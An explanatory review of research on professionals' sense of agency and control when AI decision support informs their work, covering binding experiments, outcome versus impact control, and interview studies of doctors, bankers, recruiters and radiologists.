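# Professionals' sense of agency when AI supports their decisions

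## What is a sense of agency, and how is it measured?

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychologists have studied it mostly with simple tasks, such as pressing a key and hearing a tone. It now matters at work too, because many professionals use decision support, which is a system that gives a person a prediction, score, summary or recommendation to use in a decision. For example, a recruiter sees a ranked list of applicants, a loan officer sees a risk score, and a doctor sees a suggested dose. The professional still formally makes the decision, but may not feel in control of it. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian argue in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) that a weakened sense of agency may make people less willing to accept a system and less engaged in the task.

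Suppose an AI system recommends 30 mg of penicillin, the doctor prescribes 50 mg, and the patient's pain eases. This example, in which the doses are only illustrative, comes from *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026). The paper takes its terms from the way nine doctors and five teachers talked about AI in interviews. The output is what the AI produces, here the recommendation of 30 mg. The decision is the doctor's choice of 50 mg. The outcome is what happens as a result, here the reduced pain.

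The doctor had a different degree of control at each point. The doctor had no control over the system's figure of 30 mg, except perhaps through the records the system used, but was free to choose 50 mg. The outcome depended on the prescription, the illness and whether the patient took the tablets. Asking a professional "do you feel in control?" is therefore ambiguous, especially if the question also covers how the hospital uses such outputs in general.

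### Feeling and judgement

Researchers use "sense of agency" for two experiences. The feeling of agency is the immediate, unreflective experience that accompanies actions such as typing, steering or reaching. People mostly notice it when something disturbs it, as when a cursor lags behind the hand. The judgement of agency is a conclusion someone reaches on reflection, such as "I did that" or "the system did that". Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen drew this distinction in 2008, and Limerick, Coyle and Moore built on it in their 2014 review of research on computer use, *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*.

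The doctor has the feeling of agency while entering the order. If a colleague asks the next day why the patient got 50 mg and the doctor says "that was my call", that is a judgement of agency. The doctor can base it on facts that are not part of the feeling, such as what the AI had recommended, what the guidelines allow and who had to sign.

Both can be wrong, because people have no direct access to what they cause and have to infer it. According to the comparator model, an influential account, the brain predicts the sensory result of a movement as it issues the command, then compares that prediction with the actual result. A close match produces the feeling of having caused the event, and a mismatch weakens it. Limerick and colleagues describe a broader view in which prediction is only one cue, and the brain combines signals from the body with information about the situation, giving more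 weight to the more reliable cues. Misleading cues can therefore produce a misleading experience of agency. In experiments by Sato and Yasuda that Limerick and colleagues review, people took credit for an event they had not caused when it matched their expectations, and denied causing an event they had caused when it did not match. In an experiment by Farrer and colleagues, participants moving a cursor with a joystick attributed their own movements to someone else once the cursor strayed more than 50 degrees from the direction of their hand.

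Stage magic provides a clearer example of people feeling control that they do not have. Magicians use "forcing" techniques to steer a spectator towards a particular card while the choice still feels free. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) tested one of these techniques in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*. A magician laid four cards face down in a row and asked the participant to push one forward. The third card from the participant's left is the easiest to reach, and 52% of participants chose it, compared with the 25% expected if choices were spread evenly. Participants were unaware of this tendency. Reminding people that they were making a decision weakened the effect.

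*Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026), a theoretical paper, explains why such a choice can still feel like one's own. The spectator really does look at the cards, settle on one and push it, and people take these actions as cues that the choice was theirs. The magician has changed only the odds. In a different trick, the criss-cross force, the spectator divides the deck wherever they like, but the cut has no effect on which card appears. Many people still feel that they controlled the result. As in the first trick, if the screen shows 30 mg of penicillin first and in bold, the doctor may compare several doses, commit to one and feel that the choice was theirs, although the layout made that dose more likely.

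People can also make the opposite error and not feel in control even when they play a central causal role, according to *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026), an article on how AI challenges concepts built around humans. An official who approves a long list of machine-prepared cases may feel like a bystander, even though no case goes through without that approval.

### Ratings and time estimates

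The simplest way to measure a sense of agency is to ask people, after they perform a task, how much control they felt or how far they caused the result, and record their answers on a scale. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, for example, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) asked people how far they had caused a game character to move, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). Explicit ratings of this kind capture the judgement of agency. They work for any task and any stretch of time, so researchers can use them as easily in a hospital as in a laboratory. However, people give these ratings after the event, when they have had time to reflect, so knowing the outcome or wanting to appear competent can influence their answers.

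Implicit measures try to assess the sense of agency without asking people about it. The most common one relies on intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras reported it in 2002. In the original method, a participant watches a hand move round a clock face and presses a key at a moment of their choosing. A tone follows, typically after 250 milliseconds. In some blocks the participant reports where the clock hand was at the key press, and in others where it was at the tone. The researcher compares these reports with control trials in which the key produces no tone, or the tone sounds without a key press.

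When the key press causes the tone, people place the press slightly later than in the control trials and the tone slightly earlier. Suppose the press moves 15 milliseconds later and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier. The perceived interval is then 250 − 15 − 45 = 190 milliseconds, and the binding effect is 60 milliseconds. The interval doesn't seem shorter when a machine moves the finger, which is why Haggard and colleagues connected the effect with intention.

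Interval estimation is a quicker method that does not use the clock. People estimate how long the gap between an action and its effect lasted, and researchers treat shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency. The method cannot show whether the perceived time of the action or of the effect has shifted, but it lets people look at a more complicated task, and most studies of people working with machines use it. With either method, binding is mainly useful for actions whose effects follow within a second or so, and Limerick and colleagues caution that it may not suit interactions on much longer timescales.

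### The flight-automation experiment

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in a simulated cockpit instead of the key-and-tone task. They knew of no earlier study of the sense of agency in such an applied setting. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA took part, none with particular expertise in flying. Each watched an aircraft follow a planned route until another aircraft appeared in the way. The participant or the automation then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. After a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict.

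The software always detected the conflict. The rest of the work moved from the person to the machine in steps:

| Condition | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and implementation | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| Full automatic control | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

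Every participant completed all four conditions in random order, with nine trials in each. After each trial they estimated the delay between engagement and the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. After each block of nine they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

With each step towards full automation, the time estimates grew longer and the ratings fell. The automation level accounted for a large share of the variation in each (partial eta squared of 0.69 for the estimates and 0.79 for the ratings, where 1 is the maximum). The effect on time estimates appeared at the two longer delays but not at 750 milliseconds. Berberian and colleagues also correlated each person's estimates and ratings across the four conditions. The average correlation was −0.84, which they took as support for using binding to measure the sense of agency.

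That correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It rests on four points per person, one for each level of automation, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across those levels. It does not show that the two measures agree when the level of automation stays the same. Full automation also differs from the other levels because nobody pressed anything, and participants estimated the time between a green light and a sound.

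In the other three conditions, the participant made the same button press, with the same delays after it. Yet the gap felt longer when the autopilot had chosen the heading, and longer still when it had also set the heading. This suggests that what people did before the press affected how they experienced its result. The condition in which the autopilot chose the heading but the participant set it is a little like a doctor entering a dose that an AI has recommended. An important difference is that the doctor can refuse the dose, whereas the participant couldn't refuse the heading.

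Pagliari and colleagues list several later experiments in which automation lowered the sense of agency and others in which it raised it. In one that found an increase, people steered a dot while the computer silently ignored their wrong commands. When the controls responded with a delay, which made the game very hard, participants felt more agency with this help than when the computer carried out every command. Succeeding at the task seems to have affected their sense of agency more than having every command carried out.

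### Do the two measures agree?

Binding and ratings did not rise and fall together when people worked with a machine in three studies from 2026, each of which tested this in a different way. This suggests that the two don't measure the same thing.

Didion and colleagues studied people who instruct a computer to act for them. In the more realistic of their two online experiments, 50 participants played a game in which a ghost collected or lost points by moving left or right. The participant pressed a key, a synthetic voice announced a direction, and the ghost moved that way. In the specific condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key, while in the general condition they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

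Participants judged the gap between their key press and the voice as short, which indicates binding. There was no binding between the voice and the ghost's movement. Choosing the direction didn't affect either estimate, but it strongly affected the ratings. Participants mostly judged themselves in control of the movement when they had picked the direction, and mostly not when the computer had. Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over the computer's first response to an instruction but not over the final outcome, even when they judge that they caused it.

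The contrast between feeling and judgement is partly a product of the set-up, because the second gap began with the computer's voice, not the player's action, while the rating question covered the whole sequence from key press to movement. The result about choice holds despite this objection. Giving people a real say over what happened changed their judgement but not their sense of time.

The measures moved in opposite directions in *Working with an online artificial partner enhances implicit and reduces explicit sense* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026). Participants who believed that an artificial partner could also act in a shared task reported less control but showed stronger binding. The effect came from the partner's apparent ability to act, not its mere presence. The lower ratings fit earlier results in a University of East Anglia thesis, *The sense of agency when working with human and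 robotic partners*, where people reported less control over their own actions with any partner, whether they thought it was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026) found the widest gap in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*. They seated 46 students in pairs, each holding a motorised arm that moved a cursor and pushed back against the hand. Pressing one of two virtual buttons with the cursor set off a tone after 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds, and the students estimated the delay. They moved the cursor alone, shared it with the other student, or shared it with a computer that picked a button at random, never switched, and pulled the student's hand towards that button.

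At the end of the session, the students rated their agency in each condition from −3 to +3. The ratings averaged 2.57 when they acted alone, 0.24 with another person and −2.24 with the computer. Their time estimates did not differ overall among the three conditions. For a true delay of 500 milliseconds, the estimates averaged 489 milliseconds alone and 491 with the computer. Sharing control did move estimates of the shortest and longest delays towards the middle, but this is a different pattern from weaker binding. The two measures agreed within human pairs, where students who felt that they had pressed the button intentionally showed stronger binding than those who did not.

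Woolford and Suzuki suggest that binding reflects how predictable the link is between a movement and its effect, more than whether the person intended it. When a machine moves someone's hand to press a button, the person still feels the click and hears the tone at the expected time. In a compatible account, Le and colleagues propose that ratings reflect a conscious attribution of responsibility, while binding reflects how strongly the mind represents the causal link between action and effect. Toida reviews other research that found binding between purely mechanical causes and their effects.

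This makes binding much less useful for studying professionals. It does not reveal feelings that people's ratings hide. An employer who wants to know whether loan officers feel in charge of their decisions will learn more from a well-worded question that specifies what they are supposed to be in charge of.

### Agency over the decision

Most laboratory tasks measure the sense of agency over an action or its effect. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that they skip the earlier stage of deciding and proposes studying agency at three levels. Outcome-level agency is the experience of causing an external effect, such as a tone or a light. Action-level agency is the experience of starting and controlling a bodily movement. Decision-level agency is the experience of originating a decision and committing to it, whether or not any movement follows. Kong treats deciding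 as a mental action because a person can select, revise or withhold an intention.

This fits clinical and office work far better than a button press does. A doctor signs an order with the same click after ten minutes of thought or a glance at the recommendation, so the click carries almost no information about control. A prescription's effect may come days later, far beyond the interval over which binding occurs, and depends on much besides the prescription. Sometimes the right decision is to withhold a drug, which leaves no action to measure. AI can also influence the decision before the click. In Kong's example, a diagnostic tool may steer a clinician's choice of treatment by making some options more salient and framing the trade-offs between them, without restricting the clinician's movements.

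Some evidence suggests that people can feel agency without moving. Kong cites an experiment by Lopez-Sola and colleagues in which participants reported similar agency over a sound whether they believed a movement or a thought had triggered it. Triggering a sound is very different from making a treatment decision, though. Kong's central claim about AI is a prediction that has no data yet. Suggestions from an AI should lower people's ratings of having made the decision themselves, while measures of agency over the outcome stay the same. Kong proposes testing this by comparing choices that people generate themselves with choices they adopt after an AI has strongly suggested or framed them.

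Toida's account of forcing gives a reason to doubt that the ratings will always fall. If a person still compares the options and commits to one, the choice can feel entirely their own, however much something else shaped it. Toida allows that this feeling may break down when the outside influence is very strong or when people recognise it, so the two views may each hold for different kinds of AI output. A recommendation labelled "AI" is easy to recognise, and may well make a doctor feel that the choice of dose was less their own. A default setting or the order of a list is easier to miss, so the doctor may still feel that the choice was entirely theirs.

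Toida also separates three statements that a single question about control would merge: "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided". After signing for 30 mg, the doctor could sincerely affirm the first two and be mistaken about the third. Ratings can record whether the doctor feels guided, but measuring how much the recommendation changed the dose requires comparing what doctors prescribe with and without it.

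## What can a professional control: the outcome, or how the output is used?

A professional who works with an AI output can have two kinds of control. Outcome control is a say over the result in a case, including the power to change or override the AI's proposal. Impact control is a say over how people use the output, which covers whether it counts, how much weight it gets, and the purpose and consequences of its use. A doctor who may prescribe 50 mg when the system recommends 30 mg has outcome control. If the hospital also counts how often each doctor departs from the recommendation and uses the figure in annual reviews, the doctor can still choose the dose but has no say over this other use of the recommendation.

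Process control means having a say in how people build or configure the AI system. The doctor would have some if the hospital asked for their opinion on which patient records the system should draw on, or which of two models to buy.

These are working definitions of outcome control and impact control, and the two overlap. When a doctor decides alone and nobody else sees the recommendation, a doctor who can override it can also give it no weight. The difference matters once an output reaches other people or affects later decisions.

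### Other meanings of "outcome control"

Authors use "outcome control" in several senses. The term, like "process control", comes from research on procedural justice, which studies whether people see the way a decision was made as fair. In Thibaut and Walker's model, people see a result as fairer when they have more control over the process that leads to it and over the decision itself. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) applies this model to algorithms. There, process control covers the evidence, its presentation and the rules for interpreting it. Outcome control is the ability to appeal or modify a decision after it is made, an idea drawn from what Houlden and colleagues called "decision control".

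In one experiment, 71 people in 23 groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves and could then adjust the division together. Being able to adjust it made the result seem fairer to them. But a loan officer with outcome control has a say over somebody else's loan, so research on the people a decision affects doesn't automatically apply to the professionals who make it.

Studies of AI users give "outcome control" still more meanings, so two studies that report on it may not have given people the same power. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) defines it as the ability to appeal or modify a model's predictions. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng's later account of this research, describes it as agency over how predictions enter into decisions, which is closer to impact control. *AI and Agency*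 (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the gains in capability that people get from AI, and "process control" for their control over the experience of using it. *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* (Westphal, Vössing and colleagues) uses "decision control" for the power to adjust a system's recommendations.

### One risk score, four arrangements

Suppose a man on parole has missed two appointments, and someone must decide whether he goes back to prison. A risk tool rates him 8 out of 10. His parole officer thinks this is too high because the tool gives a lot of weight to a burglary from twenty years ago. The officer's options depend on who decides the case and whether the score has to go in the file.

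| | The officer may leave the score out | The score always goes in the file |
|---|---|---|
| **The officer decides the case** | Outcome control and impact control | Outcome control only |
| **A parole board decides the case** | Impact control only | Neither |

If the officer decides the case and is allowed to leave out the score, they can give the man a warning, and no one has to mention his score of 8 again.

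If the score always goes in the file, the officer is completely free to make the decision but has no say over how the score is used afterwards. The officer can still give the warning, but the score of 8 will be recorded beside it, and the man's next officer may treat it as a fact about him. If the man commits a crime, an inquiry will see that the officer went against the score.

If a parole board makes the decision but the officer may leave out the score, the officer can withhold a score they distrust, though they can't ensure that the man stays out of prison. This impact control can also give the officer a little outcome control, because the board bases its decision partly on what the officer sends.

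If the board decides and the score always goes in the file, the officer only passes on the papers.

An officer who makes the final decision may still have less influence over it than the right to override suggests. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the general point that choosing whether to use an AI's output does not by itself establish control over the resulting action. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), a system can shape a person's judgement by shifting their attention and confidence, while the person remains responsible for the final decision. The 8 might make the officer look harder at the old burglary and feel less sure about a warning, even though the rules haven't changed.

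### Assistant, arbiter and manager

The four arrangements concern who may do what, but workers must also answer for what happens. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) studied both by interviewing 16 workers in the United States: six doctors, five bank workers, a recruiting director, a marketing manager, a supply chain analyst and two crew members whose chain used a system to schedule their shifts. All had used their system for at least three months. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half at the person's workplace, where they demonstrated how they used the system.

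The researchers then compared the workplaces by asking who issued the decision, who could influence or contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences when it failed. They use "authority" for issuing the decision and "accountability" for having to justify or explain it, or bear its consequences. They found AI in three roles, which they call assistant, arbiter and manager.

The doctors used AI as an assistant that suggested diagnoses or flagged possible anomalies on scans. They made the decision and were responsible for it, and checking and overriding the output was a normal part of the job. They therefore had outcome control and, within each case, a good deal of impact control, since they chose how much weight to give the output.

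The doctors had less say over what the system showed them. One radiologist wanted a warning when the thickness or angle of the scan slices might make the system less reliable. Several doctors wanted to see the alternatives it had considered. Experienced doctors preferred short signals they could quickly check against their own judgement, while trainees needed fuller reasoning to learn from, but the systems gave everyone the same support. Lee and colleagues conclude that control in this role means being able to adjust the support to one's expertise, which is a small amount of process control.

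For the bank employees, AI was an arbiter. An automated underwriting system approved or refused loans, and the employees told customers the decision. One banker said that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He had no explanation and could only apologize.

Two branch managers had seen refusals that they thought missed something important, such as a bankruptcy that followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The system gave them few ways to record the exception, add context or change the result. They had almost no outcome control, and they had no impact control because the bank treated the system's answer as the decision. One banker hoped to learn which "levers" to pull so that a refused application might fit the criteria. This would be indirect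 outcome control, since the banker would change the application instead of the decision.

In the management group, AI was a manager in the sense that everyone came to expect its recommendations to be followed. The recruiting director could choose a different candidate from the one the system recommended but would have to explain this to the team, where "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The director still had outcome control, but using it required a justification that following the recommendation did not. The organisation had also made the recommendation the starting point for discussion, which left the director with little impact control.

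The crew members had less formal power but sometimes exercised control informally. One said that when a visitor came to check whether they were following the system, they followed it for a while and then went back to doing what they preferred. The supply chain analyst, by contrast, complained that people who ignored the system disrupted everybody else's work. The crew member also wondered whether one colleague was always at the bar because that person was really faster. Explaining a single shift would not answer this, since the complaint was about a pattern. For Lee and colleagues, control in the manager role means being able to challenge the rules and data that produce such patterns.

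Lee and colleagues use the term accountability-authority asymmetry for situations in which workers must answer for an outcome even though the authority to decide it has moved partly or wholly to the AI. The bank employees are the clearest case, because they have to justify refusals by an underwriting system they don't control. Customers don't control the system either, but the term doesn't apply to them because nobody asks them to justify the refusal. Whether people actually blame the worker when something goes wrong is a separate question.

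*Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, a clinical framework from 2025, classifies the human's role differently. The human can be a controller, who accepts or rejects the algorithm's suggestion; a peer, who makes an initial decision that a further procedure combines with the algorithm's; or a recipient, who only carries out the algorithm's decision. The doctors in the interviews were controllers and the bank employees were recipients. The recruiting director would also count as a controller, which shows that the classification captures who takes part in the decision but not the consequences of disagreeing or who has to explain the result.

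The main weakness of the interview study is that the AI's role coincides with the participants' occupation. The AI was an assistant for every doctor and an arbiter for every bank employee, so the interviews can't show whether the bank employees' frustration came from their lack of authority or from something else about banking, such as facing disappointed customers all day. Comparing banks where staff may override the system with banks where they may not would help separate these explanations. The roles are also not fixed to professions. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* reports interviews about AI that acts with more autonomy. One theme was "delegating action without delegating responsibility", which sounds much more like the bank employees' position. However, the participants were mostly responding to a concept the interviewers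 had described, so this is better evidence of what they expect than of what has happened.

### Choosing the algorithm and reviewing its cases

Much of how an output will be used is decided before any professional sees a case. Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings* argues that a company's basic business decisions probably shape AI's effect on workers more than the workers' immediate managers do. For example, a company that wants its workers to have a lot of autonomy is more likely to value decision support they are free to ignore.

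*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev et al., 2024) models this division of power with two roles. The strategic decision-maker chooses the algorithm and its goals. The practical decision-maker reviews the algorithm's recommendations and makes the final decision about each person. In the paper's example, an employment service uses an algorithm to predict each jobseeker's chances from features such as age, gender and care duties, and to recommend whether to fund a training course. A caseworker, who knows the labour market but not the algorithm, makes the final decision.

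The strategic decision-maker wants the algorithm A with the highest score on

F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + w₂ρ₂(A) + …

Here g is the main objective, such as the number of people who find work. Each ρ is a statistic that stands for a social value, such as the fall in unemployment among women, and each weight w sets how much that value matters.

Caseworkers' final decisions, not the algorithm's recommendations, determine what happens to jobseekers. If caseworkers can change any recommendation, the strategic decision-maker has no control over which values the service realises. Even if caseworkers may change only a small share, a strategic decision-maker who ignores these changes can pick the wrong algorithm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that algorithm A would score 100 if caseworkers followed it exactly but could fall to 70 after the permitted changes, while algorithm B would score 90 and could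 fall only to 85. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that a cautious strategic decision-maker could compare the worst results that caseworkers might produce with each algorithm, which here favours B.

The strategic decision-maker limits the caseworker in other ways besides choosing the algorithm. Even a caseworker who could predict perfectly who would find a job after training might fund everyone whose chances pass some threshold, without knowing that the service also wanted to encourage certain groups to gain qualifications. And a goal for the whole country may depend on decisions in other districts that the caseworker can't see.

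Tschiatschek and colleagues illustrated these conflicts with a computer experiment on a standard Boston housing dataset of 506 entries, using simulated decisions in place of a reviewer's. The model predicted whether house values were above the median, with penalties for decisions that tracked the proportion of Black residents or the property-tax rate. The researchers gave the two penalties weights of 0.5 and 0.25, then found that a wide range of other weights would have led to the same decisions in all but 1% of cases. They take this to mean that a reviewer who changes very few decisions can blur the values that the strategic decision-maker chose.

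A less dramatic reading is that the weights made little difference in this dataset, since very different weights produced almost the same decisions. In that case, a reviewer who blurs the differences between them has not changed much. Another part of the experiment is more persuasive. When the researchers replaced a growing number of recommendations with the answer that was correct in the historical data, the fairness measures got worse, which they attribute to bias in that data. A caseworker could therefore make each decision more accurate, as measured against historical data, and still work against the service's goals.

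Courts provide evidence from real decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reviews a study by Stevenson and Doleac of risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. Higher scores led judges to give longer sentences, and lower scores led to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The tool did not bring the gains in public safety that its designers had anticipated. In a randomised trial of another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, Imai and colleagues found that showing judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions. The judges may have ignored the score or already agreed with it, or its effects in different cases may have cancelled out.

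The Virginia judges show how outcome control can turn into impact control. A judge who gives one young defendant a shorter sentence decides only that case, but when many judges regularly discount high scores for young people, they in effect change what the score means in that court, although nobody gave them a say over the policy. An individual judge might not notice this influence, since it only appears across many cases.

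### Which restriction costs the most felt agency?

None of this work measured how much each kind of restriction weakens the sense of agency. The closest evidence comes from experiments on everyday life that did not involve AI. In *The impact of restricting ‘what’, ‘when’ and ‘how’ decisions on experienced agency*, Vernhout, Marien and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine an institution deciding what they would do, when they would do it or how. For example, a company may set the dates of an employee's holiday but let the employee choose the destination.

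In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 150 people online and used five topics, including planning a holiday, making a work plan and improving one's health. For each topic, participants saw all eight combinations of who decided what to do, when to do it and how. They rated their freedom of choice, control, how restricted their autonomy felt and how responsible they would feel for failing. The researchers averaged these ratings into one score on a seven-point scale.

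Losing the choice of what to do lowered the score most, by about 1.9 points. Losing the choice of how to do it lowered the score by 1.6 points, and losing the choice of when to do it lowered it by 1.4. Each additional restriction lowered the score further. A second experiment with 95 participants, mostly students, found the same order, with losses of about 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2 points. In the first experiment, however, some people cared most about choosing when to act.

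The size of these effects calls for some caution. Participants saw a diagram of who decided each part and were then asked how free they felt, so part of the effect may be people reporting what the diagram showed. They also took no action and faced no consequences. The order of the three losses is more informative than their size, because nothing in the diagram indicated that the "what" part should matter most.

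The parole officer loses outcome control if a board decides whether the man returns to prison. A rule that the score must go in the file limits the officer's impact control, meaning control over how the score is used. On this reading, losing outcome control should reduce the sense of agency more than losing impact control, and losing both should reduce it most.

The comparison with the experiments is uncertain because the meaning of the "what" depends on how someone describes the job. In the experiments, it was the goal. A doctor's goal is to ease the patient's pain, which the profession sets and the AI doesn't change. By that description, a system that fixes the dose at 30 mg restricts only the "how". But a doctor who sees choosing the treatment as the central part of the job may experience the same rule as losing the "what". Two doctors could therefore lose the same power and feel the loss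 differently.

In the second experiment, half the participants also read that once they reached the goal, they would be free to enjoy it as they wished. This promise did not meaningfully reduce the effect of the restrictions, although Vernhout and colleagues did not check whether participants had taken it in. They suggest that freeing one part of a decision can partly make up for restricting another. If a bank's system decides on loans, letting employees choose how and when they deal with each customer might therefore do more for their sense of agency than promising that automation will give them more freedom later.

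## Do professionals say they are in control?

Professionals who can override an AI system mostly say they control their decisions. Many also describe, in the same interview, how AI shaped the information they used to decide. The clearest example is from recruitment. Surati, Bellini and Black (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026) interviewed 22 professionals in the United States between September and December 2025.

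The participants ranged from a recruiter with one year's experience to a director with 27. All had used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in hiring. In video calls of about an hour, they described a recent hire, what they had asked the AI to do and what they did with its output. The interviewers also asked how much control participants still felt they had over the final decision.

### Recruiters who say they alone decide

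Most of the recruiters said they alone controlled their hiring decisions. One called herself "the deciding factor". The director with 27 years' experience said his team didn't use AI for any "real decisions".

The same director said that when his team prepares for a vacancy, Google's Gemini transcribes the conversation with the hiring manager and sorts it into themes. AI then generates the interview questions and the scoring rubric for candidates. He said the team doesn't "have to do too much beyond that". Another recruiter has AI summarise each candidate's answers and puts the summary in the file for the hiring manager. The full transcript is available too, but people rarely look at it.

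A hiring manager might choose between two finalists without anyone telling them whom to pick. But if AI drafted the list of qualifications, the questions, the rubric and the summaries, it has influenced what the manager knows about both finalists and perhaps why the other applicants dropped out. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" for this reason.

One senior recruiter used AI to screen résumés as well as for drafting. She said she could "almost blindly" move the 15% approved by her AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks with little supervision, on to an interview. She still felt in control because "I am still the responsible one" and "the bot is only gonna do what I tell the bot to do".

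If she can stop any of these candidates, she has outcome control over that 15%, but that control is of little use if she doesn't look for problems. She was also talking only about the people the agent approved. If nobody reads the other applications, the agent in practice decides who doesn't get an interview.

Some participants did acknowledge AI's influence. A chief executive had not wanted to hire an applicant whom someone on her team already knew. She changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant and the applicant did well in take-home assessments.

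Interviews like these are good evidence of how people understand their work, and they reveal habits that might otherwise go unrecorded, such as leaving a transcript unread. But they can't show how much AI changed the decisions. A recruiter who lets AI write a rubric might have written almost the same one alone, and nobody checked who would have got the job without AI. Measuring AI's effect takes an experiment, such as the randomised trial with analysts described later.

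The sample was also small and selective. Surati and colleagues messaged 560 people on LinkedIn to find 19 participants, and found the other three through acquaintances and referrals. They looked only for people who used generative AI in hiring, which excluded recruiters who refused to use it. Participants relied on memory, and three left out details because of company policy.

The recruiters also had a reason to say "I decide", because recruiters are expected to make the decision. An admission that they move candidates on almost blindly is more convincing, because it goes against that expectation.

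### Why people feel in control

People across occupations give four main reasons for feeling in control: they make the final decision, they are responsible for the result, they wrote the instructions, or the AI does only minor tasks.

*The Interviewer's Perspective* (Liu, Dai and McGrenere, 2026) reports a study of 18 people with experience of interviewing for research. Each conducted three short practice interviews by video, first without AI and then with two versions of an assistant. One version offered keywords when asked, and the other suggested complete follow-up questions unprompted. Participants insisted on making the "final call", and one said it was like holding the steering wheel while the AI gave a slight nudge. On average, they rated their control at 6.28 out of 7 with the keywords and 6.21 with the full questions.

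Their behaviour largely supports this. Without AI, they asked an average of 5.8 follow-up questions. With AI, they still asked about six of their own, plus about three that they took or adapted from its suggestions. They could ignore any suggestion, and the interviewee never saw it, so they had both outcome control and impact control. It is unclear whether the AI caused the increase in questions. The interview without AI always came first and the same research assistant played the interviewee each time, so participants may have become more comfortable with her.

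Some participants felt that the AI had affected their thinking even though they made the final decision. One said that its ideas could "paint over" her own line of inquiry, an effect she called "creative shadowing".

A similar thing happened to radiologists in Denmark. Galsgaard and Buch studied 14 staff at two hospitals in 2022 and 2023 for *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*. They observed staff at work as well as interviewing them, so they relied less on participants' memory than the recruiter study did. At one hospital, two radiologists normally examined each breast scan for signs of cancer, but AI had replaced the first radiologist in low-risk cases.

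A radiologist with the pseudonym Theta could overrule the AI, and found this easy when it had rated a scan as low risk. But when the AI gave a mid-range score, Theta had become more likely to recall the woman for further tests, even without finding anything on the images to justify it.

The second reader is supposed to work without knowing what the first reader thought. But the screen showed who the first reader was, and if it was the AI, Theta knew the case was low risk. Theta then zoomed in on the AI's markings to check them for errors instead of reading the image as before. Theta still had outcome control but had lost some impact control, because it's hard to ignore information you can't avoid seeing.

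Theta noticed this influence, while most of the recruiters seemed not to notice theirs. One possible explanation is that Theta could compare the new way of working with years of reading scans without AI, and with a rule that readings should be independent. A recruiter who receives a finished rubric before the first interview has no version of their own to compare it with.

Being answerable is a weaker reason to feel in control, because it gives a person neither kind of control. The head of the Danish breast-screening department said that responsibility was "always the doctor's and the doctor's alone", but the AI's score still affected Theta's recalls. But responsibility can motivate people to use the control they have. Another radiologist, Eta, discovered that two colleagues had missed a large cancer that the AI had flagged. The woman was called back only because the colleagues had noticed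 something else in the same breast. Eta now rechecks the AI's markings and spends much longer on each image. The recruiter with the AI agent also felt responsible, but this didn't lead her to check the candidates it approved.

The recruiter's other reason was that the bot did what she told it to do. Writing the instructions gives her some process control, but it gives her outcome control only if the output follows the instructions or someone catches it when it doesn't. The recruitment director said his team used an AI-generated rubric without reviewing it, and nobody noticed that item seven didn't belong there. The mistake affected how they ranked the candidates.

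Software engineers seem to both instruct the AI and check its work, at least when they know the code well. In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied ten senior and ten junior engineers in the summer of 2025. The seniors described giving the AI small, detailed tasks and insisting on changes short enough to review. The juniors worked in a similar way on familiar code.

The researchers also gave the juniors half an hour to fix three bugs in an unfamiliar application using Cursor, an AI coding tool. One stopped the agent when its edits began "spiraling" and said the fix needed only three lines. Another compared coding with agents to "free-falling" and could imagine pressing the button again and again at work. Both could instruct the tool and reject its changes, but only the first could tell that it was going wrong.

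The belief that AI does only minor tasks can be the most misleading. One recruiter described her screening tool as "basically like a filter" that saved her time, and she didn't feel the need to double-check whom it removed. Filtering may be a small task for her, but it decides the outcome for the people it removes. Whether anyone would notice a mistake is a better guide than how routine a task seems. A hiring manager would probably spot an email addressed to the wrong person, but is unlikely to spot an achievement missing from a summary if nobody opens the transcript.

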